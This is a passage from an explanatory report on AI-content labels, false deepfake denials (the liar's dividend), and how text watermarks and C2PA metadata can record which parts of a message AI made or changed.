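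The photographer's credit did little to protect the real photograph. It reduced mistaken "yes" answers by 4.3 points, but with about 720 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. If each corrected belief had raised demand by the full 10 points, total demand would have risen by only about 0.4 points, too little for the experiment to detect, since it could reliably detect only changes of at least 5.5 points.

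The version with the labelled AI image was only partly synthetic, because its text was a real article. It was the only version that led participants to rate the site's quality significantly lower than the version with the credited photograph did. A few participants thought the label also covered the text, and one wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated."

### Warnings that made people doubt real videos

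Two older experiments show how easily people can apply a general warning about deepfakes to a real recording. In 2020, when political deepfakes were still uncommon, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow placed a message above some videos (*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, 2022). The message began with "WARNING" and explained that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said, but it didn't claim that the video below was fake.

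In the first experiment, an actor played a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. The 1,396 participants saw either the original recording or a face-swapped version, and rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised this rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 for the original, so it made people more inclined to call either video fake without helping them tell the two apart.

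The second experiment is better evidence about authentic material, because the politician was real. The 1,925 participants, who all knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican, watched him promise in a 2002 debate to protect a woman's right to choose. Of those who saw the warning, 34.6% agreed that the video was fake, compared with 24.2% of those who didn't. The share who said Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion was also 14.1 percentage points lower among those who saw the warning.

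The participants' reaction was partly understandable, because a warning directly above a video looks like a comment on that video. People would probably have reacted less if they had read the same words in a newspaper the day before. The experiments are therefore closer to a test of a false AI label than of general scepticism, and Ternovski and colleagues advise against generalising the results to every kind of information about deepfakes.

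Later studies of informing people about AI have had mixed results. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) tested whether lessons about generative AI help people tell genuine news from false or just make them more likely to call news false, and found that the information made news less believable. But The Conway Daily Sun published a researcher's account of a study in which both written information and interactive games made people better at spotting political deepfakes. The content of the lesson may matter, since a warning that fakes exist gives people nothing to check.

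### When doubt increases demand for a trusted newspaper

People who trust what they see less don't always turn away from the news. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, ran a field experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two picture quizzes. One asked which picture in each of three pairs was made by AI, and the other asked where real news pictures came from. Readers answered 28% of the questions correctly in the AI quiz and 88.4% in the other.

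The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations and slightly lowered their trust in every outlet they rated, including the newspaper. The fall in trust was 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 paper and 0.05 in Campante and colleagues' slides from July 2026. Yet over the next three days, these readers visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than those who had taken the other quiz. After five months, they were about 1.1 percentage points more likely to still subscribe, which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

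The researchers argue that a trusted outlet becomes more valuable when everything else becomes less reliable, even if readers trust it a little less than before. The results from The Conversation are compatible with this. The German quiz made readers doubt pictures in general, and they turned to a newspaper that might help them, whereas the British participants who thought the picture was AI-generated suspected the outlet itself of using AI.

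About 94% of the German participants were already subscribers, and readers in the comparison group rated their trust in the newspaper at 2.91 out of 3. The rise in visits came from people who already read the newspaper heavily, and visits among light readers didn't change. Few sources start with that much trust, and the woman's own account doesn't, so doubt that sends people to an established newspaper could mean fewer people believe her clip.

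Stable traffic or subscriptions don't prove that people still believe a publisher's authentic material. Some readers may be visiting more often because they are less sure what to believe.

The increase in concern may not last. A follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining difference between those who had taken the AI quiz and those who had taken the other quiz. But participants took only one quiz, while people see AI labels repeatedly, and none of these experiments measured the effect of seeing labels for months.

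### Chesney and Citron's argument

Chesney and Citron described the liar's dividend in a 2019 law review article. From the summaries by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, and by the Greek journalist Βλαχάκης (2026), in *«Είναι AI»*, the argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Software can produce convincing recordings of events that never happened.
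2. The public learns that this is possible.
3. People who know it become less sure of genuine recordings too.
4. Someone caught on a genuine recording can therefore call it fake, without needing any actual fake to point to.
5. Enough people believe the denial, or become unsure, for that person to escape some of the consequences.

The first two steps are secure. In the surveys for *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes was 22% in February 2021 and 8% in November 2022. The warning experiments support the third step, at least when the warning is next to the recording. The fourth step is also sound, because people certainly make such denials. Only the fifth is in doubt, because a denial that is plausible in principle can still fail to persuade anyone who has watched the recording.

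Labels could strengthen the third step by reminding people that fakes exist, and the fourth by giving the speaker something to cite. The argument also implies that people who honestly warn the public about fakes make false denials more credible.

### What false denials gained in experiments

Schiff and colleagues tested the fifth step in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. In four of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. In making this claim, the politician either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or blamed political opponents.

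Against written reports, the two versions raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed.

Video was much harder to deny. Two of the experiments showed some participants a clip of the remarks instead of a transcript, giving four tests of a false deepfake claim. Only the November 2022 test in which the politician blamed opponents produced a significant gain, of 0.14 standard deviations. That experiment ran just after an election, when party loyalties were strong, and more people had heard of deepfakes by then. The data can't show which of these mattered, or whether the result was due to chance.

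The support politicians gain by calling written reports misinformation may also have little to do with AI. In a separate comparison, claiming misinformation earned more support than apologising did, but not significantly more than a plain denial, which politicians could use long before video could be faked.

In early 2024, Grohmann and colleagues showed 182 people in Germany a real video of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, and asked them to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

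This experiment compared the lie with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk at work, so its result doesn't necessarily reverse the earlier one for video. Without a group in which the politician stayed silent, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the lie helping and how much from the apology hurting. In the researchers' own analysis, people's belief that the clip was manipulated explained only about a sixth of the difference.

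Participants who read an apology from one of the two politicians were asked whether the clip had been technically manipulated. Their average answer was 4.09, where 4 means "undecided", so on average they were unsure even after the politician had accepted that the video was real. The participants were mostly students, and the clips showed foreign politicians they didn't know, so this may not hold for a local audience watching its own mayor. Still, a publisher can't assume that people will believe a real video just because nobody has denied it.

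The 2024 paper's finding that denials fail against video may not hold for audiences now. Its newest data are from 2022, before convincing video generators were widely available, and the German experiment doesn't settle what has changed. A repeat with current audiences should include silence, an apology and a deepfake claim. It should also include an audio-only recording, which the American experiments left out, because cloned voices are now easy to make.

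### Denials outside the laboratory

Politicians were calling genuine evidence fake before AI made it easy. Schiff and colleagues mention the Spanish foreign minister Alfonso Dastis, who in 2017 dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". People who make such claims can now blame AI specifically. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers, defending a lawsuit over a fatal crash, argued that recorded remarks by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, although the video had been on YouTube for years. According to Βλαχάκης, the judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify under oath.

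The denial by the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol, described in the first section, also failed to convince the public. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* analysed 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement, of which 91.4% expressed distrust and 1.9% expressed belief. The most common theme in the distrustful replies was that AI could not have produced the recording, partly because it contained overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes. That argument was reasonable in July 2023 but is much weaker now. The same denial might therefore convince more people today, although many also distrusted Ardol for reasons unrelated to technology.

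People sometimes disbelieve genuine recordings even when nobody is lying about them. In 2026 Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video from a café to disprove rumours of his death. Βλαχάκης reports that many users called the genuine video AI-generated and that one detection tool scored it "96.9% AI". In a Pennsylvania case cited by Ternovski and colleagues, police accused a woman of faking a video of cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

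These mistakes can help someone claim a liar's dividend, though they aren't examples of one themselves. If a platform turned that detector's score into a label, anyone who wanted to dismiss the video could cite the platform. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of authentic clips would mislabel 10,000 of every million.

Other denials are too vague to classify. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated imagery. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he didn't identify the images. Real and AI-generated images of the same violence can circulate together, so the accusation may well have been true of some images. But it could cast doubt on all of them, and nobody can check it against a particular recording. A newsroom that reports such a claim should ask which recording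 the speaker means and which part is supposedly fake.

Known cases can't be used to estimate how often people succeed in falsely denying that a recording is genuine, because after a successful denial the recording would probably be on record as a deepfake. The known cases are known because somebody established that the recording was genuine, which also makes the denial fail.

### Adding labels to the test

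No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI labels make false denials more effective. The experiments by Schiff and colleagues and by Grohmann and colleagues varied what the politician said, not how platforms labelled other content. The claims that labels increase the liar's dividend and that precise labels reduce it are therefore plausible extensions of Chesney and Citron's argument.

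A publisher could test both by showing people the woman's original clip in a feed of other posts. It would vary the labels on those posts and whether the mayor calls the clip AI-generated. These invented figures show the share of people who believe the street flooded.

| Labels on the other posts | Mayor says nothing | Mayor calls the clip AI | Loss from the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
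| "Made with AI" on every post with a synthetic part | 76% | 60% | 16 points |
| Labels naming each synthetic part | 79% | 70% | 9 points |

The column in which the mayor says nothing shows how much the labels alone reduce belief. Generic labels lower it from 80% to 76%. The last column shows how much the denial reduces belief under each kind of label. Generic labels double that reduction, from 8 percentage points to 16. If the test left out the silent mayor, researchers would see only that belief fell from 72% to 60%, and would mistakenly attribute some of the general scepticism to the liar's dividend.

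The 76% could still understate the scepticism, because the implied authenticity effect raises belief in a clip without a label. To separate the two effects, the researchers could show some participants the labelled feed and later show them the woman's clip on a different site that never labels anything. A missing label there wouldn't suggest that the clip is authentic, so any remaining loss of belief would be scepticism carried over from the feed.

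The test also needs a question about support for the mayor. In most of the American experiments, false denials raised support without measurably reducing belief in the scandal. The only clear drop in belief, from 44% to about 35%, was in the last experiment, where participants were asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Some voters may reward a politician for fighting back, whatever they think happened.

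Such a test has to be large because it compares one difference with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that generic labels raise the loss from 8 points to 16, it would need about 960 people in each of the four groups compared. If labels added only 4 points to the loss, it would need nearly four times as many.

To learn about partly synthetic messages, the researchers would repeat the test with the news site's version of the clip, which has real footage and a cloned voice. The mayor's denial should then cover the footage, because a claim that only the voice is AI-generated would be true, and people who believed it would not have been fooled. The test should show whether "Voice generated by AI; footage original" protects belief in the flood better than "Made with AI" when the mayor says the whole clip is fake.

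### Credentials for authentic footage

Publishers could go beyond labelling AI-made material and attach proof to material made without AI. Content Credentials, the signed metadata that can record a file's editing history, can also record that a camera captured a picture. If the woman's phone had signed her footage, the mayor would have to explain the signature as well as the pictures. Supporters therefore expect credentials to weaken false denials.

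Evidence for this is indirect. When Schiff and colleagues followed a politician's false claim with a fact-check rejecting it, the politician's gain in support disappeared, so independent confirmation may help. But that gain had been only 0.08 standard deviations, so there was little to remove. In the British experiment, the photographer's credit also stated where a picture came from, and it barely changed people's answers. A valid signature is harder to fake than a credit, which anyone could type, because a forger can't simply copy the signature onto a different picture. Viewers would need to understand this before the signature could reassure them.

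The main objection concerns real footage without credentials. Once viewers expect a signature, the mayor can ask why the woman's clip lacks one. Suppose 10 of every 100 clips are fake and no fake carries a valid credential. The table shows how likely a clip without credentials is to be fake as more authentic clips gain credentials.

| Authentic clips with credentials | Clips without credentials, out of 100 | Chance that one of these is fake |
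|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 11.0% |
| 50% | 55 | 18.2% |
| 90% | 19 | 52.6% |

As credentials help more people show that their clips are authentic, they make authentic clips without credentials harder to believe. When few authentic clips have credentials, the objection is weak, because a clip without them is almost as believable as before. When 90% have them, 19 clips are left without credentials, of which nine are authentic and ten are fake. A viewer who knew nothing else would then be right to think that the woman's clip was probably fake.

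Two earlier findings suggest that audiences react this way. In the headline experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, people became less willing to share unstamped true headlines when other true headlines were stamped "TRUE". In the 2023 study of provenance information, incomplete or invalid information lowered trust even in honest content. The second result matters for footage that loses some of its credentials when somebody edits or reposts it.

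People without credentials are unlikely to be a random group. Someone with an old phone may be unable to sign a recording, and someone filming police violence may not want to attach any record to the file. Such witnesses often have the recordings that powerful people most want to deny.

If viewers know that a phone cannot sign its recordings, they can't infer anything from a missing signature on a clip from that phone. But they rarely know which phone a stranger used, and a forger can claim to have used an old one.

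Experiments have not settled this dispute. No published study appears to have attached credentials to some authentic recordings, left them off others, and then had somebody falsely deny both. The test needs the recordings without credentials because a study of signed footage alone could find that credentials work and miss the harm to people whose authentic recordings lack them.

Until someone runs it, a newsroom can limit the damage by keeping the original file of any unsigned footage, confirming the location, finding a second witness, and publishing what it checked: "Filmed by a resident on a phone that does not add credentials. We matched the street to earlier photographs and spoke to two neighbours." This takes longer than reading a signature, but it also rebuts denials that a signature can't, such as the mayor's claim that the street is in another town.

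## What the marks attached by AI systems can record about parts

A platform that receives the flood clip has only the file and any marks that AI systems left on it. The two main kinds of mark are watermarks, which are patterns in the content too faint for people to notice, and signed metadata, which is a written record attached to the file. Signed metadata can record which part AI made but is easily lost, while a watermark is harder to lose but usually shows only that AI was involved somewhere.

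### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, so a random number normally determines which one is used. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead.

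Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) describes how it chooses each token:

1. The software combines the key with the recent words to get a seed, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same key and words.
2. From the seed, it calculates a score for each token in each of several rounds.
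3. It draws a set of candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token can appear more than once. Three rounds need eight candidates.
4. The candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher score in that round goes through. A tie is broken at random. The last one left becomes the next token.

Suppose a model is writing the flood caption and has reached "the town". For the next word, it might draw "closed" five times, "shut" twice and "sealed" once, and the scores determine which is used. The scores would be different after other words, so the watermark doesn't favour "shut" throughout a text. If only one word fits, all eight candidates are the same and the scores have no effect.

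Someone with the key checks a text by recalculating the scores of its tokens and averaging them. Marked text tends to have a higher average because the marking process favours high-scoring tokens. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), the published version of SynthID-Text carries no message, and its detector returns only a score. The mark therefore cannot record that a text is a translation, or that a person wrote the first half. Some newer designs, such as *MirrorMark* (2026), can carry a short message.

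A simplified watermark, with one round and two candidates, shows how much detection depends on length and on freedom of choice. Scores run from 0 to 1. When the two candidates are different words, the winner's score averages two-thirds. When they are the same word, it averages one-half, as in unmarked text. *TextSeal* (2026) measures SynthID-Text by how many standard deviations the total score lies above the total expected by chance. For the simplified watermark, that number averages about

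z = 0.58 × f × √N

where N is the number of tokens and f is the share of them for which the candidates differed. A detector that accepts a 1% false-alarm rate needs a z of at least 2.33.

| Text | Tokens | Share with a real choice | Average z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flood caption, counting each word as a token | 12 | 50% | 1.0 |
| A short article written by AI | 200 | 50% | 4.1 |
| A short article that AI only proofread | 200 | 10% | 0.8 |
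| A long report that AI only proofread | 2,000 | 10% | 2.6 |

Real watermarks use more rounds, so their figures differ, but they are also weaker in short texts and in texts with few free choices. A detector would probably miss the watermark in the flood caption, although AI wrote every word of it, and would have a better chance of finding one in the long report, which a person wrote.

### What Claude's marks show

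Anthropic describes the same limits. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so factual passages carry less of the watermark. Computer code also carries less, because much of it has to be exact. If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of a person's text, the watermark can appear only in the corrections, and there may be too few of them to make it detectable.

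A detected watermark shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Translation is the most awkward case, because Claude chooses every word of a translation and the result therefore carries a watermark. If the news site had used Claude to translate the woman's account of the flood, the English text would be marked in the same way as an account that Claude had invented.

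The site's translation would be hard to detect in practice, because forty seconds of speech is only about 100 words and someone would first have to transcribe the cloned voice accurately.

When Anthropic announced the marks, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers' own text could carry an AI signature even if they used Claude only to tidy, translate or format it. According to Anthropic's explanation, translation can leave a signature, but light tidying is much less likely to. Heavy rewriting falls somewhere in between. The detector's score can't show how heavily Claude rewrote a text, because a long text with light edits can score the same as a short one that Claude wrote.

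*Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) describes objections from small businesses and fiction writers who feared that a mark would make partly assisted work look wholly artificial. Edwards, a law professor, still thinks the marking is reasonable. The AI Act doesn't require a mark where AI only helps with standard editing, but it doesn't forbid one either. If the law allowed marks only on entirely AI-generated text, they would do little to alert readers to AI involvement. This is a good defence of the watermark as a sign that AI may have been involved, but not as proof of authorship.

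A missing watermark means even less. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a passage can lack one for innocent reasons, such as being very short, having been paraphrased or mixed with other writing, or coming from a model that didn't yet support marking. By early December 2026, the company had added watermarking to many older models as well as its new ones. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

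Most people can't check for the text watermark because the detector is in private preview, though news organisations and fact-checkers are among those who can apply for access. Anyone can use a free tool to check the signed metadata that Claude attaches to image files such as PNGs and JPEGs. But according to Anthropic, that metadata records only that the file was made or processed with Claude, which is no more specific than a generic label.

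Other companies' marks cover different kinds of content. *Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University blog post, says Claude marks only text and files because it doesn't generate audio or video itself, whereas Google uses SynthID on text, photos, audio and video. Google and OpenAI both put SynthID watermarks on AI-generated images, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026). Companies that use the same method can't necessarily read each other's marks. Anthropic says its key can't identify text from another company's AI, which would have a different key.

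For the flood clip, Claude's marks could cover at most the translation and the caption. Any mark on the voice has to come from the company whose system cloned it.

### What signed metadata can record

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard behind Content Credentials. The standard's basic unit is the manifest, a digitally signed set of statements about a file. Each manifest contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which lets software detect later changes to the file. A valid signature shows who signed the manifest and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its statements are true.

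C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how version 2.4 of the standard handles AI. A manifest lists actions, beginning with "created" for a new file or "opened" for an existing one. It also lists ingredients, which are the files and other inputs used to make the result. An ingredient can be the original of an edited file, an added component, or an input to an AI model, such as a prompt.

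A field called the source type shows whether AI was involved. One value is for media made entirely by an AI model, another is for existing material that AI has enhanced or corrected, and a third is for a composite with at least one AI-generated element. The third value would accurately describe the whole flood clip but would not show which element AI made. However, software can attach a source type to each action or to an individual ingredient. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) points out that a single file can therefore distinguish a human-made original from a later AI edit.

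The "changes" field is the most useful one for identifying parts. It can specify an area of a picture, a period of time, a range of frames or pages, a passage of text, or a single track such as the audio, and software can combine these. In one of C2PA's examples, AI replaced a speaker's face between 32.5 and 47 seconds, inside a rectangle 30% as wide and 45% as high as the frame.

If the news site had also erased the number plate from its footage, a full manifest for the flood clip might record these steps.

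| What the editor did | Action | Source type | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the woman's file | Opened | Whatever her phone recorded, if anything | Whole clip |
| Added the cloned voice | Placed | Made entirely by AI | Audio track, 0 to 40 seconds |
| Erased the number plate | Edited | Existing material changed with AI | Rectangle at lower left, 10 to 15 seconds |

A platform could use this manifest alone to name the synthetic parts of the video. The manifest doesn't cover the caption, because the caption is on the web page and not in the video file.

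The standard also has an optional AI disclosure, which can record the name of the model and how closely a person supervised it. This could help distinguish a translation that a person checked from an automatic one, but only if somebody filled in the disclosure honestly.

The main weakness is that software can leave the "changes" field empty. C2PA recommends filling it in whenever AI changed only part of a file, but says that some editing tools don't work within clearly defined regions. A valid manifest may therefore show that AI edited a photograph without showing where. A platform that took an empty field to mean that AI changed the whole photograph would wrongly attribute unaltered parts of some photographs to AI.

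### A prototype that records editing by region

Roop, an image-editing prototype that Sahni and colleagues described in October 2026, shows that a detailed record of an image's regions can still be the wrong record for an audience. Its heat map uses warmer colours for regions that involved more back-and-forth with the user. Roop ranks the regions by adding up the user's chat messages, previews and requests for more options, plus one point each for rejecting or applying a suggestion. If the user paints over a region and types an instruction, that region automatically gets the warmest colour.

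If an editor painted over a number plate and typed "remove this", Roop would therefore show the greatest possible human involvement, even though AI had generated every new pixel. A viewer who took the warm colours to mean "more AI" would be wrong, because they mean more human involvement.

Some of the 20 users objected to this scoring. One agreed that the map was "very spot on of what I touched" but called it "too simple of a calculation", because AI had decided what the added rubble looked like. A finer map wouldn't separate the user's idea from the AI's details, since both are in the same pixels.

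The record also had gaps. Roop's last step blends the edits together and can alter the lighting and contrast of the entire picture, but the map doesn't include those changes, so an area it shows as untouched may have changed in the final image. Even for a local edit, Roop sends the image model the full picture and instructs it to preserve the surroundings. The selected region therefore shows where the user wanted a change, but AI may have changed other areas too.

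It seems safer for a disclosure to record the affected area and the operation, as C2PA's fields do, and to leave out any score for who deserves credit.

### What the EU Code requires from providers

The final EU Code normally requires providers that sign it to mark audio, images, video and text in files such as PDFs with both digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. A provider may use a single technique if it can prove that this works at least as well. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens doesn't need one. PPC Land notes that, under the Code, this threshold is expected to fall as methods improve. About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission.

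The news technology body IPTC (2026), which maintains the list of source types that C2PA uses, says that C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's description of signed metadata. A provider that signs the Code will therefore probably use a format that can record regions and time ranges. But the Code doesn't require the provider to record them. The text published by the European Commission requires the metadata to record whether content is AI-generated or manipulated, and only encourages providers to add the type of operation, such as removing an object.

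To keep things simple, the Code advises providers to combine several operations into a single marker, but this could make it harder to identify which parts a tool changed. If a tool erased the number plate and sharpened the water, one combined entry might not show which change happened where.

Under a draft on which the European Commission consulted, providers were expected to coordinate the marks in a message that combined media, so that its picture, sound and text each carried a compatible signal. The final rules for providers leave this out. Detection tools are allowed, but not required, to report how much of an item AI changed and where.

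Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks. At present, IPTC says, someone checking for watermarks has to try each company's system in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, using at least one of these approaches:

- a standard way of sending a query to the right detectors
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that identifies which detector to use
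- a detector shared by several companies
- something else that works comparably well.

Freshfields explains that the second draft would have made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for audio, images and video, whereas the final Code offers it as one option. Any of these approaches should make it easier to find out whose AI was involved, but none requires a company to identify the synthetic part. A publisher that wants this information should ask about it before choosing an AI tool.

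### Why finding the synthetic part is harder

If a mark doesn't record which parts of a message are synthetic, a checker has to look for them by running a detector on the message piece by piece, and each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

Suppose a newsroom divides a one-minute recording into 60 one-second windows, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of authentic windows. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an authentic recording is

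1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 45%

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per window, the chance of wrongly suspecting an authentic recording falls to 0.6%. The newsroom would then wrongly suspect about six of every 1,000 authentic recordings, compared with about 450 at the higher rate.

A lower false-positive rate requires a higher threshold, so the detector misses more of the synthetic windows. Short windows make this worse because each contains little evidence. If a fully synthetic minute scores 10 standard deviations above chance, it is easy to detect, but each second of it scores only about 1.3 on average (10 ÷ √60).

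Suppose only six consecutive seconds of a recording are synthetic, perhaps because somebody cloned one sentence of an interview. The table compares three ways of finding those seconds, each set to give a false alarm on at most 1% of authentic recordings.

| Where the detector looks | Threshold | Average score if six seconds are synthetic | Chance of catching them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole minute at once | 2.33 | 1.0 | 9% |
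| The right six seconds, known in advance | 2.33 | 3.2 | 80% |
| Every six-second stretch in turn | 3.57 | 3.2 | 34% |

Checking the whole minute dilutes the cloned sentence with 54 authentic seconds. Checking each six-second stretch separately avoids this, but there are 55 places where one could start, so the threshold has to be much higher. The 34% counts only detections in the exact stretch, and including overlapping stretches would raise it slightly. In practice, the checker also wouldn't know how long the synthetic passage was and would have to try several lengths.

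Whole modalities are much easier to check because they require fewer tests. The newsroom needs only two to check the flood clip's picture and sound separately. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 2%. If the company that cloned the voice watermarked the audio, and the newsroom has access to its detector, a positive result would identify the synthetic part. A watermark on the picture might be less helpful. If an editing tool watermarked the whole frame, the detector could flag all of the footage because of one erased number plate.

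Mixed text is a harder case. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) points out that earlier research mostly tested whether an edited text still contained any watermark, or how much. Much less is known about which words still carry it, especially when editing has left only scattered traces. Even a perfect map of the surviving watermark would miss some AI-written words, because names, facts and set phrases leave the AI no real choice of wording.

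*TextSeal* presents a watermark designed to be detectable in individual passages. The paper stresses the need to control false alarms because, in legal or regulatory use, one can amount to a wrongful accusation. A false alarm can do particular harm when somebody has signed the passage. For example, flagging the third paragraph of an interview amounts to accusing the journalist who wrote that paragraph.

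### What gets lost when files are saved, cut or combined

Signed metadata is often lost by accident. Anthropic gives the examples of converting a file to another format, re-saving it and taking a screenshot. Edwards points out that text loses all its file-level metadata when somebody copies it into an email or another document. A watermark is embedded in the content, so it can survive all of these. The Code requires signatories' marks, taken together, to withstand common changes such as compression, cropping and recording from a screen, as far as technically feasible.

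The most precise information is therefore usually lost first. After somebody re-saves the flood clip, a platform may no longer find a record that AI made the first 40 seconds of the audio track. It may find only a watermark, and only if it uses the right company's detector.

Taking an excerpt can also make the recorded times wrong. If somebody removes the first eight seconds of the clip, the erased number plate appears between two and seven seconds, but the original manifest still gives 10 to 15. Editing software that supports C2PA should sign a new manifest that lists the original clip as an ingredient, but a platform that reads the old times still has to work out how they apply to the new clip. Cropping a picture similarly makes recorded positions wrong, even if they are percentages, which C2PA recommends over pixels for pictures that may be resized.

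An excerpt can also leave out the synthetic part but keep the record of it. If another site mutes the flood clip, the file's history still records that the voice was made by AI. A platform that searched the history for any use of AI would label the authentic, silent footage as AI content. To avoid this, it would have to check whether the synthetic part is still in the file.

When a message combines the output of several systems, each company can mark only its own contribution. In the flood clip, one company's system might translate the woman's words, a second clone her voice and a third erase the number plate, and none of the companies sees the finished clip. The editing software can combine their records if they arrive intact. If a component has no manifest, the software can still record it as AI-generated, but then the only evidence is a claim by whoever signs the finished clip. C2PA also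 allows software to shorten a long history to a summary of the AI involvement, which could remove the details about parts.

Some rules aim to reduce these losses. Signatories to the Code must try to keep existing metadata when somebody puts a marked file into their AI system. So if the woman's phone had signed her footage, the tool that erased the number plate should have tried to keep that record. But the Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. According to Edwards, California's AI Transparency Act will go further in 2027 by requiring platforms with more than a million users not to strip watermarks from the content they host, as far as technically feasible.

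A news site can sign a manifest listing every part of the finished clip and keep a copy on its own server, since C2PA allows a manifest to be stored separately from the file. That copy would survive even if reposted versions of the clip lost their manifests, but anyone who saw a repost would still have to know where to find it.

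## Turning a machine-readable mark into words people can use

A checker (software that looks for marks) produces results, such as a detection score or a valid signature, that somebody has to put into words. If the wording is careless, a correct result about the voice in the flood clip can give people a false impression of the footage.

### Four results and how to word them

A checker may find a mark in a part, find no mark, find damaged or conflicting marks, or be unable to check the part. These invented wordings are for a checker that examines the flood clip part by part.

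| Result | Sentence to show | Sentence that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mark found | "AI made or changed at least some of the sound between 0:00 and 0:40." | "This video is AI-generated." |
| No mark found | "We found no AI mark in the picture. AI could still have made or changed it." | "The picture is authentic." |
| Mark damaged | "Someone changed this file without updating its signed history, so we can't show every edit." | "Invalid content." |
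| Marks contradictory | "The file's history lists the sound as a microphone recording, but we found an AI watermark in it. We can't tell which is right." | "Original sound, verified." |
| Not checkable | "The caption is too short for us to check." | "No AI found in the caption." |

A mark usually shows only that at least some of the content was made by AI. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe how an attacker could exploit vaguer wording. The attacker uses an AI tool to erase something trivial from a real photograph and lets the tool mark the result truthfully. A crude checker then labels the whole photograph AI-generated. The mayor could do this to the woman's original footage by erasing one floating leaf. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edit is and, if possible, a small copy of the original, so that viewers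 can judge whether the edit matters.

A missing mark doesn't prove that a part is authentic. As *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) concludes, missing credentials leave an item's origin unresolved.

It would also be wrong to treat a missing mark as a warning. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) advises treating content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". But by mid-May 2026 only 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests, so following this advice would mean doubting a great deal of ordinary phone footage, including the woman's. How much a missing mark should change anyone's mind depends on how widely marks are used, as with a missing label.

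Even the careful sentence could do harm if a platform put it under every unmarked clip, because it would constantly remind people that fakes exist. It is better to show it only to people who ask for a check and on messages in which another part carries a mark. If the notice on such a message doesn't mention an unmarked picture, viewers may assume that the checker cleared it.

Damaged and contradictory marks should be explained in plain words because the technical terms are misleading. In C2PA's guidance, "valid" means that nobody has tampered with the credentials or the content since signing, and "trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's list. A viewer could easily take "trusted" to mean that the content is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) says that C2PA wasn't designed to determine authenticity. It also says that the standard should aim for agreement between checkers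 but doesn't, so two checkers could give different results for the same file. A notice should therefore name the checker that was used.

Many parts will be impossible to check. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

### Google's checker in the Gemini app

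Google's Gemini app already checks a video's sound and picture separately for Google's SynthID watermark. Users upload a video and ask whether Google's AI made it. In an example from the December 2025 launch, quoted by PPC Land, the app found the watermark "within the audio between 10-20 secs" and none in the visuals.

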